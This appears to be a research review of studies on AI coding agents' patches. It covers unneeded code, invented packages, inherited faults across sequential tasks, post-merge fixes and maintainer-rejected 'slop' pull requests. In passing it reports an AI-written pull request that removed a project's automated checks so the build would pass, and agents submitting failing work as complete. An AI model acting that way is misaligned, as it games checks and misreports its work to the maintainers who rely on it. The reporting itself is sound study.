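Models that solve similar numbers of tasks can write very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code units per solved task. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left an average of 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to have lower necessity precision (rank correlation −0.59).

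Goel and colleagues found little evidence that unneeded code comes from agents forgetting to clean up after debugging. On SWE-benchVerified, only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself.

### What the unneeded code does

Code that the tests don't need can still change what a program does. To measure this, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called each unneeded unit of code. They ran each script on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded units they could check, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on some inputs.

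For 1,263 of the 3,559 units, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had probably met a real requirement that the tests missed. For another 1,586, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the unit, so the agent had added something the developer had not. For the remaining units that changed behaviour, the results were mixed or the developer's patch matched neither version.

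Goel and colleagues then used these results for a stricter check, in which a unit also counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. This reverses the comparison:

| A unit counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
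| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The second rule favours developers because it uses their own patches as the standard. Any developer unit that changes behaviour passes automatically, while an agent's unit passes only if the developer made the same choice. The third rule doesn't have this problem, but it counts even harmful changes as needed. The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

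Whether an extra change is welcome depends on the user's intent. Suppose the theatre's agent also makes `unique_emails` drop addresses without an "@" sign, which the developer's version keeps. Under the stricter check, this change would count as unneeded. The manager might be glad to lose the broken addresses, or might plan to correct them by hand. No human reviewers have judged the study's units, so the study shows that agents often make unrequested changes to behaviour, but not how often users would object to them.

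### Self-audit and pruning

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded code after the agent has finished. In a self-audit, the model receives its own patch and the issue, writes a justification for each block of changes, and removes the blocks it can't justify. Pruning removes a unit if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. In the table, the stricter check determines which units count as unneeded.

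| Result | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Removed units that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Unneeded units removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Average necessity precision, before and after | 0.924, 0.944 | 0.936, 0.975 |
| Patches still correct afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The self-audit did little damage but missed almost two-thirds of the unneeded code. Pruning found about twice as much, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. The method never removes a patch's last code unit, so it couldn't change 1,468 of the 2,495 patches. All the failures came from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

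Most of the needed code that pruning removed handled cases that neither set of tests covered, so pruning can delete code that meets an unstated requirement. Pruning also worked on only 37% of the patches, mainly because many sessions left no separate test command that researchers could rerun. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed hardly helped, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

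Luo and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely. Across four systems, it cut the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4%, and it preserved or raised the number of solved tasks in almost every setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to do the same job, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. However, the trained model's patches added about 40% fewer net lines than the developers' patches, and tests alone can't show whether it also removed code that the developers had a good reason to write.

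### Eight kinds of mismatch

A patch with no unneeded edits can still contradict another part of the project. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) built programs that look for such contradictions without running the code. They defined eight kinds of failure and searched for them in 336 pieces of code from a controlled experiment and in 43 real projects written largely by AI.

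| Failure | Example | Experiment | Real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved name | Importing a module that doesn't exist | 2 | 62 |
| Invented internal interface | Calling a project function with arguments it doesn't accept | 3 | 177 |
| Missing or invented package | Importing a package the project doesn't list | 3 | 474 |
| Configuration mismatch | Reading a setting that nobody declared | 12 | 148 |
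| Missing resource or result | Opening a missing file, or failing to return a promised value | 29 | 270 |
| Faulty control flow | Placing code where it can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Mismatch between two files | Sending `user_name` when the other file reads `username` | 18 | 5 |
| Missing access check | Leaving a page unprotected when similar pages require a login | 0 | 0 |

Mothukuri and Parizi express each kind as a rule that a consistent project must satisfy. The rule for configuration concerns environment variables, which are settings that a program receives from the system it runs on:

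for every unprotected read of a variable k in the new code, k ∈ declared variables

Suppose an agent adds this line to the theatre's mailing program:

```python
api_key = os.environ["MAIL_API_KEY"]
```

If the variable is missing, Python stops with an error. The detector collects such reads unless they have a default value or code to handle the error. It then searches the project's settings files for each variable's name and reports any it can't find.

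The rule for access checks concerns routes, which are the addresses and actions that a website responds to:

for every sensitive route r, r has the required access check

A program doesn't know which check a route requires, so the detector infers it from similar routes. Suppose the theatre's website has ten routes for managing members. Nine require a staff login, like the first of these two, but the agent forgets the check on the route that deletes a member:

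```python
@app.get("/members/{id}", dependencies=[Depends(require_staff)])
def show_member(id: int):
    return load_member(id)

@app.delete("/members/{id}")
def delete_member(id: int):
    remove_member(id)
```

Both functions work, and a test that deletes a member as a staff user will pass, but anyone on the internet can now delete members. The detector groups the routes by the kind of data they handle and finds the most common check in each group. If at least 90% of the routes in a group have that check, the detector reports any route in the group that can change or delete data without it.

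This detector found nothing in either set of code, so the study provides no evidence of how often models make this mistake. Mothukuri and Parizi point out that many of the real projects protect the whole site at once instead of each route. The detector's threshold is another likely reason. The detector accepts groups of four or more routes, but it can report a missing check only in groups of at least ten, because if one route out of nine lacks the check, only 89% have it, which is below the threshold.

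### The controlled experiment and the real projects

For the controlled experiment, Mothukuri and Parizi took 60 tasks from ten established Python and TypeScript projects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, wrote the code with varying amounts of the project in their prompts. The detectors found 67 failures in 42 of the 336 results. Tasks that affected several parts of a project had about 45 failures per 100 attempts, compared with 16 for single-file changes.

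Type checkers, which look for values of the wrong kind, found two of the 67 failures. The projects' tests, security scanners and simple text searches found none, so the existing tools missed 65 failures (97%). That percentage covers only the failures that the new detectors found. Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the comparison before building the environments the projects normally run in. Tests that ran the new code in a complete environment might catch more, since a missing setting usually causes a crash.

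The researchers checked 20 of the 67 failures by hand and confirmed them all. The other 47 belong to the two largest categories, where they kept refining the detectors to remove false alarms. This refinement makes the detectors more accurate, but it isn't an independent check.

Extra context changed which failures occurred but didn't reliably reduce their number. Prompts with only the task description led to 8 failures in 96 attempts, while prompts with ten files chosen for their similarity to the task led to 24 in 72. When the prompt included the relevant files, the configuration failures disappeared, but 18 failures of other kinds remained in 72 attempts. The prompts with less context also covered some tasks that only GPT-4o attempted, so these rates aren't strictly comparable.

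The detectors reported 1,152 problems in the 43 real projects, with at least one in 35 of them (81%). One project, a web application, passed its type checks and security scan but had 11 reported problems. Seven of the 11 involved four settings, such as a Google Maps key, that no file in the project declared.

The total probably includes false alarms. Developers often keep secret keys on the hosting service instead of in the project's files, where the detector checks for them. The package detector matches Python packages by name, but a package can have one name in the code and another in the registry. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import `yaml`. This could inflate the largest category, which has 474 reports. Mothukuri and Parizi also didn't run the detectors on comparable projects written by people, so the 81% doesn't show that AI-written projects are worse.

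### Invented packages and functions

The best-known mismatches are names that models make up. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classified the errors that GPT-3.5 and five smaller models made on 230 Python tasks. Of these errors, 43.53% conflicted with the task's requirements, 31.91% with general programming knowledge and 24.56% with the project. In one case, a model wrote a call to `generate_default_schema`, a plausible name for a function that the project didn't have. In another, a model passed a number of years to Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time but accepts only units such as days and weeks.

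Those models couldn't see the whole project, so they often had to guess. A modern agent can search for the function's name or run the code and see the error. Invented names are most likely to remain in code that the agent's tests never run, such as a handler for a rare error.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often newer models invent package names. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked the packages they named against the official Python and JavaScript registries. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). In a 2024 study using the same questions, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best rate has hardly changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.59%. But DeepSeek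 V3.2, the only open model in the new study, did about as well as the commercial ones.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, partly because they assumed, like the patchwork detector, that a Python package is imported under the same name it has in the registry. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented were correct imports of real packages registered under different names. The models had no tools for looking up a package, so the rates for agents may be lower.

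Installing an invented package normally causes an error. But if an attacker registers the name and publishes malicious code under it, the installation succeeds. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several models with one package. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware.

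A user can also introduce the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request mentioned `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Following this request literally can't give the user what they want, and a quick search of the registry would have shown the mistake.

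Many wrong names were correct in an earlier version of a library. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 AI-written files that used fast-changing libraries such as LangChain, which is used to build applications on language models. It found 93 imports of real components from the wrong place but only 28 imports of things that didn't exist. GPT-5.2, for example, imported LangChain's PDF reader from a module that no longer contained it. Training models on more public code won't necessarily fix this, because much of that code uses the old location.

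Tools that check code without running it can catch some of these errors. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found that older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 used non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of their answers. Existing tools detected 14–85% of these errors, depending on the model and the tasks. After examining errors by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal tool of this kind would catch at most 48.5–77%, because some errors appear only when the program runs.

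More context can also change which names a model invents. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), models wrote tests for existing projects with and without extra information about the code. For Go projects, invented packages fell from 23.2% to 3.9% of the errors involving invented or misused interfaces when models had the extra information, while invented functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. The functions' share would have risen to about 89% if their number had stayed the same and only invented packages had become rarer, so the increase doesn't mean that the models invented more functions.

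## Experiments in which agents build on earlier changes

Most benchmarks reset the codebase after every task, so a flawed patch affects only that task. In a real project, each change starts from the code the last one left behind. A messy patch could work but still harm later changes because the next agent struggles to read and extend it. A patch could also miss a requirement without anyone noticing until later work depends on it.

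Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) focus on messy code in *SlopCodeBench*, observing that a program can pass its tests while becoming increasingly hard to extend. If messiness is the main problem, agents should do worse on agent-written code even when that code passes all its tests. If missed requirements are the main problem, agents should do worse mainly when the code they inherit already fails tests.

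### Three tasks in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built to separate these explanations. It has 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the commit histories of 50 Python projects. The researchers looked for commits that made a single testable change, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and kept them in their original order. The median change was 17 lines in one file, not counting tests. Of the 200 second and third tasks, 145 extend, modify or depend on something from earlier in the sequence.

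For each task, the agent receives a short instruction based on the commit message and any linked issue or pull request. Two outside reviewers confirmed that the hidden tests check only behaviour the instruction requires. The developers had written the tests for 192 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers wrote the rest from the instructions alone. The researchers applied the developers' patches in order and kept a sequence only if all earlier tests still passed after each patch, apart from tests of behaviour that a later patch deliberately changed. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code caused the failure, not a conflict between the developers' patches.

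Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. The five systems were Claude Code, OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, SE-Agent and Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps. Each ran with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving 1,996 pairs of attempts. Every task began in a new session, so only the code carried over.

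All ten combinations solved fewer tasks when building on their own code than on the developers' code. The average success rate was 40.0% on their own code and 45.6% on the developers', a loss of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the loss.

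When success also required every earlier test to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. Even on the developers' code, agents broke an earlier test in about a quarter of the later tasks they solved.

### When the inherited code already fails

In 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs (68%), the agent's own starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks. The table separates these pairs from the rest. "Full success" means that the agent solved the new task and all earlier tests passed.

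| Agent-built starting code | Pairs | Full success on developers' code | Full success on agent's code | Difference in full success | Difference in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 points | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 points | −1.4 points |
| Passes them, and does not already solve the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 points | −1.1 points |

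The gap disappears when the inherited code passes the earlier tests. For the 619 pairs in the last row, the confidence interval for the difference in full success runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any disadvantage is probably tiny. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a small loss is still possible.

The 21.9-point gap in the first row comes partly from how success is measured, because an agent that inherits a failing test can't fully succeed without repairing a fault that nobody mentioned. That doesn't explain the 7.6-point loss on the new tasks themselves. The pairs with failing starting code account for about 92% of the overall loss on new tasks.

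In 28% of the failing starting points, the agent had produced no valid patch for the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, names were missing or functions didn't accept the expected arguments. Some of those names may have been impossible to guess, since the tests often use names the developers chose. But the agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 percentage points lower when the only inherited failures were wrong results.

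One of these faults spread from one task to the next in `python_unidiff`, a library that reads patches. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its method for splitting the text into lines removed the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the library's main class accept text as well. The agent reused its faulty method and failed again. When it started the second task from the developers' code instead, it chose a method that kept the line endings and passed.

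In a real project, developers tend to add tests along with the code those tests check, so an agent could often notice such a failure by running them. The 68% may therefore be too high for projects with good tests. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests from earlier tasks after every change, but they didn't measure how much this would help.

### The parse_crontab case

A patch that passed its tests can also harm later work. The `parse_crontab` library reads schedules for cron, a tool that runs programs at set times. The first task was to make its `CronTab` class work under Python 3, which no longer has the older `xrange` function. The developer fixed this for the whole file at once:

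```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    _number_types = (int, float)
    xrange = range
```

Under Python 3, these lines make `xrange` another name for the newer `range` and list the accepted number types in one place. Claude Code, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced only the old code inside `next()`, the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next, so a reward based on those tests would have been the same for both.

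In the third task, the agent had to make the program accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. Later code in the project, in a part of the file unrelated to this task, used the names `xrange` and `_number_types`. The agent succeeded when it built on the developers' code, which defined both names. When it built on its own code, 8 of the 10 tests failed because the names were undefined.

It was fair to expect the whole file to work under Python 3, but nobody could have guessed `_number_types`, a name the developers had made up. It is also unclear how code using that name got into the agent's version, because Pan and colleagues say elsewhere that they left out the commits between the selected tasks.

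This case clearly shows how a missed requirement can cause trouble later, but it is not typical. The agent's starting code had passed the earlier tests, and agents that started from such code did about as well as agents that started from the developers' code. Of the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, there were 36 in which agents fully succeeded only when starting from the developers' code and 53 in which they did so only when starting from the agent's.

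### CodeThread

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' code with developers' code using CodeThread, a framework that turns an existing benchmark task into two steps. First, the researchers delete the bodies of the relevant functions, and an agent rewrites them from a description. The researchers keep the new version only if it passes the existing tests and doesn't already solve the benchmark's original issue. The agent then tries to resolve that issue twice, once on its own version of the functions and once on the developers'.

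Four models ran in the SWE-agent harness, with one attempt per task on each version. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model worked on its own code. It covers only the 406 tasks for which all four models had a usable first step. The task counts for the first three benchmarks and the bottom row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
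|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All tasks | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a single task, and the 12.5-point drop on FeatBench comes from two. Across all tasks, three models did clearly worse on their own code, while GPT-5 solved the same number on each version.

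Patel and colleagues looked for a cause in the 454 cases, across all the tasks each model had completed, in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. The successful attempt was on the developers' code in 64.3% of them. They used a regression on 405 of these cases to test whether differences between the two versions predicted which attempt would succeed. The regression included four standard measures of maintainability: two of how complicated a function's branches are, one of the number of statements, and one based on the number of operators and operands. For the inherited code, all four had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

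When the agent's version differed from the developers' in how it checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt that built on the developers' code would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). In one case, the agent had added a `disabled` property to a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The existing tests missed the problem. In the second step, the agent repeated the mistake on a new option, and all nine new tests failed.

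These results explain only part of the loss. The regression had little predictive power overall, and its estimates for the maintainability measures are imprecise, partly because complicated functions also tend to be long. A language model also examined 262 cases in which only the attempt on the developers' code succeeded and the agent's rewrite differed from that code in more than style. The agent's second patch left the difference in place in 85.9% of these cases, but the model traced the failing test to that difference in only 20.6%. Many of the other failures may be due to chance, since each attempt ran only once and in 162 cases only the attempt on the agent's code succeeded.

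### Messy code or missed requirements

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) directly tested the effect of messy code in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. They work at SonarSource, which makes the code-checking tool SonarQube. They had agents either clean up a messy project or degrade a clean one, creating six pairs of codebases. The two codebases in each pair behaved the same but had different numbers of SonarQube warnings. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in the cleaner codebase and ten times in the messier one, for 660 runs in total.

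The agent passed an average of 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. It worked more efficiently on the cleaner code, using 7–8% fewer tokens and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often. The study used one model, and its authors wrote all the tasks, but the pass rate was no lower on the messier code even though it had plenty of room to fall.

The abstract of *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), which describes an experiment much like CodeThread, reports larger increases in complexity and length on agent-written code. So agents may well leave messier code, but the evidence that this makes later tasks fail is weak. Pan and colleagues also found no clear link between failure on the next task and any of six properties of the earlier patches, including their complexity and extra lines, though they had only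 36 failures to analyze.

Overall, the data better support missed requirements as the explanation. The main difficulty is that CodeThread's agents did worse even though their starting code had passed all the existing tests, while SWE-Maintain's agents did no measurably worse when starting from such code. Differences between the experiments could explain this. CodeThread's agents rewrote whole functions, which gave them more chances to change behaviour that no test covered, and the next task usually concerned the same functions. CodeThread also discarded rewrites that already solved the next issue, which may have been some of the agents' best.

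If the first explanation is right, both experiments point to the same cause, and passing the earlier tests is only a rough sign that the code meets its requirements. Neither experiment rules out that messy code causes problems over a longer period. SWE-Maintain's sequences contain at most two inherited patches, most of them small, so mess has little time to build up.

### Longer sequences

Performance falls much further when agents make larger changes over a longer period. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 development milestones from seven projects, averaging 570 changed lines each. Its score rewards new behaviour that works and penalises damage to old behaviour. Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but at most 38.03% when they built on their own earlier code. They kept adding working features at a fairly steady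 rate, but the damage to existing ones accumulated. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a test that an agent breaks early and never repairs can count against several later milestones.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on 73 features, each built up over two to ten stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed all their tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of the stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Faults inherited from earlier stages can't account for all of that difference, because some features are harder than others and there was no comparison with developers' code. But *FeatureArc* also found inherited faults in 72.9% of the later stages that failed. In 94.9%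 of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

### Why agents leave inherited faults in place

Agents in SWE-Maintain were not told to repair old faults, which could explain why they rarely did. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made repair part of the task by giving agents the original request and another agent's unfinished work on it. The earlier agent had submitted the work as complete, but the work failed at least one hidden test. On tasks from DeepSWE, the median submission already passed 98.4% of the tests.

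Five models still did far worse when they started from this nearly finished work than when they started from the untouched project. GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 68.9% to 15.4%. In 58.9–88.2% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Lack of ability can't explain most of these failures, because the same models passed 72.8–88.4% of those tests when they started from the untouched project.

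The agents tended to treat the existing work as a guide to what remained, instead of checking it against the request. Some files needed changes that the earlier agent hadn't made. Models edited these files in 40.5–47.9% of runs that started from the untouched project, but in only 6.7–15.0% of runs that started from the unfinished work, although they often opened them. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which the model had passed when it started from the untouched project.

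## Pull requests, company data and developers' reports

Records of ordinary work, such as a merged patch that someone has to repair a week later or a complaint typed into an agent's chat window, show agents in real use. In an experiment, researchers choose the task and decide what counts as success, but here nobody wrote down in advance everything the user wanted. Researchers have to infer missed intent from what people did next, and people repair, reject and complain about code for many other reasons.

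### Fixes after a merge

If agents' patches often miss something that reviewers also overlook, the patches should need more repairs after maintainers merge them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and compared them with 5,044 that people had written for the same popular open-source projects.

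A later pull request was a candidate fix if the project merged it within 30 days, it was labeled a bug fix, and it changed at least one of the same files as the earlier pull request. Because two pull requests can change the same file for unrelated reasons, Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each candidate repaired the earlier pull request's change. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes it accepted and found that 54 (90%) were genuine.

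The main comparison covers a smaller group, because the two sets of pull requests overlap only until June 2025 and each needed a full 30 days of follow-up.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests compared | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% (74) | 2.34% (95) |

The odds of a fix are the number of pull requests with one divided by the number without:

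odds ratio = (74 / 1,938) / (95 / 3,968) ≈ 1.59

Comparing agents and people only within the same project raises this slightly, to 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, at 1.3 extra fixes per 100 merges.

Of 263 verified fixes to agents' pull requests, 69.6% came from the agent that opened the original pull request, 27.4% from people and 3.0% from other agents. A person may have found the bug and asked the agent to repair it, so the figures don't show that agents noticed their own mistakes.

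Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, and the human pull requests in it are a curated set. If that set leaves out many human pull requests, the study will have missed fixes that people wrote. People mostly repair human code, so most of the missing fixes would be to human code, which would make agents look worse by comparison. Missing these fixes would also inflate the share of repairs that agents wrote.

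A different count gives the opposite result. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) started from commits that fixed bugs and used an algorithm to trace each bug back to the commit that introduced it. Agents' merged pull requests contained a bug-introducing commit slightly less often than people's did, at every stage of development examined. So it remains unclear whether agents' merged code has more bugs than people's. Neither count is a good measure of missed intent, because a bug fix may repair a simple crash, and a patch that copies a shared rule may never prompt a fix.

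The decision to merge is an even weaker signal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs faster and found that the strongest predictor of acceptance was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. Fixes that removed code were also accepted more often than fixes that added it, but the description, the tests and any attached measurements made no detectable difference. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Peralta and colleagues found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. METR's review avoided part of this problem by hiding who had written each patch.

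### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Many maintainers call low-value AI-generated work "AI slop." Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label used this or a similar term. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 from 76 projects. Two projects accounted for 42% of them: Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

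Most of these patches were small. The median patch added 33 lines and changed two files in a single commit, and two-thirds of the patches linked to an issue. In a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, the median pull request also changed two files in one commit. But projects merged 84.7% of those pull requests and only 11 of the 1,786 here. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six and a half hours.

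Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions and categorized the reasons that maintainers gave. A pull request could have more than one reason. The table lists the most common reasons and two rarer ones about the purpose of the change.

| Maintainer's reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| The contribution broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated (no other reason) | 117 |
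| The change had no value | 92 |
| It broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| It did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| It fixed a fault that never occurs, or added a feature nobody had discussed | 46 |

The 439 unexplained closures are 25% of the 1,779 pull requests that were still online when the researchers read them, although the abstract describes most of the closures as unexplained. Without the two largest projects, the share is about 10%.

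The researchers group the reasons closest to a missed intent under "unaware changes". The group covers changes with no value, fixes for faults that never occur, trivial edits, and work on issues that belonged to someone else or were still under debate. One pull request "fixed" behaviour that the developers had intended. Maintainers gave these reasons 158 times, for at most 9% of the pull requests, though the reasons may also apply to some that were closed without explanation. Another patch removed the configuration of a project's automatic checks so that the build would pass, which looks more like gaming the checks than misunderstanding the task.

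This sample contains only pull requests that maintainers had already labeled as bad, so it can't show how good AI-written pull requests are in general. It also can't show how common bad ones are, because most projects don't use such labels. Maintainers may also mistake a beginner's work for a model's, although only 4.1% of the contributors objected.

### From more code to finished work

If agents wrote a lot of code that missed its purpose, companies would see a large rise in code and a smaller rise in finished work. Several studies report roughly this pattern, but it has other possible causes.

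Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using data from Jellyfish, which tracks software teams' work. According to Jellyfish's description of a preliminary version of their paper, AI tools made coding faster and code quality didn't seem to suffer, but business results had not yet caught up. This only weakly supports the idea that the extra code was wrong, because widespread mistakes should eventually show up as lower quality. However, a quality measure based on bugs would miss a well-made feature that nobody wanted.

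*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of when they used AI tools. It is a matched event study, which pairs developers who adopt a tool with similar developers who don't and compares how their activity changes around the adoption date. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

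The gains shrank as the work moved from writing code towards a finished product. MIT Sloan, in a summary of what appears to be the same research, lists the stages as writing lines, organizing them into files, committing them, submitting pull requests, merging them and releasing the product. Commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average project now involves about 1.9 times as many commits (2.8 / 1.5).

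Missed intent could explain some of this, since a patch that does the wrong thing leads to more patches. But the gap would appear even if every patch were right. Suppose a feature takes ten days, four spent writing code and six on planning, review and release. An agent that makes coding 2.8 times as fast cuts the four days to about 1.4, so the feature takes about 7.4 days. The team then finishes about 35% more features, far less than the 180% increase in coding speed. Agents may also split the same work into smaller commits, or developers may start more experiments they never mean to release.

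Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, describe a dispute over what happens to the time that AI tools save. Supporters expect engineers to spend it on more creative work, while critics argue that firms have just demanded more code. If the critics are right, some of the extra code may have little effect on business results because it was already a low priority.

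Matching can't remove every difference between adopters and other developers, either. Someone about to start a busy project has a good reason to try an agent that month, and would have made more commits even without it.

### Testing and documentation after adoption

A further worry is that developers grow careless once an agent does the writing, so that they stop catching its mistakes. Awan (2026) tested this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, using records of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents. Practices were changing everywhere during this period, so the study also followed 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. It subtracted their change from the adopters' change, a method called difference-in-differences:

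effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (controls after − controls before)

The adopters' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved somewhat. Their coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the control projects. Awan therefore attributes the laxer reviews to wider changes in software development and finds no evidence that agents made developers less diligent.

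The results are evidence against simple neglect, but they don't show who did the extra work. Agents often write descriptions and tests themselves, and Goel and colleagues found that tests made up most of agents' extra edits. A developer may not understand a change despite its longer description, and the added tests may check the wrong behaviour. The control group may also include AI-assisted work, because developers can use a chatbot without leaving a trace in the project. If so, AI tools could still account for part of the trend towards laxer reviews.

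### How often users push back

Records of conversations between users and agents show intent more directly, because users often say what they wanted. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Language models labelled each user message as a correction, a rejection, a report of a failure, or none of these.

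In the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the data, users pushed back in roughly 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This supports Haing and colleagues' remark that models rarely ask by default, although many turns may not have needed a question.

The 46% is far too high as an estimate of misunderstandings, because it includes reports of ordinary bugs and messages from users who changed their minds after seeing the result. Most sessions also ended reasonably well. A model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50. Human raters scored a sample about as highly.

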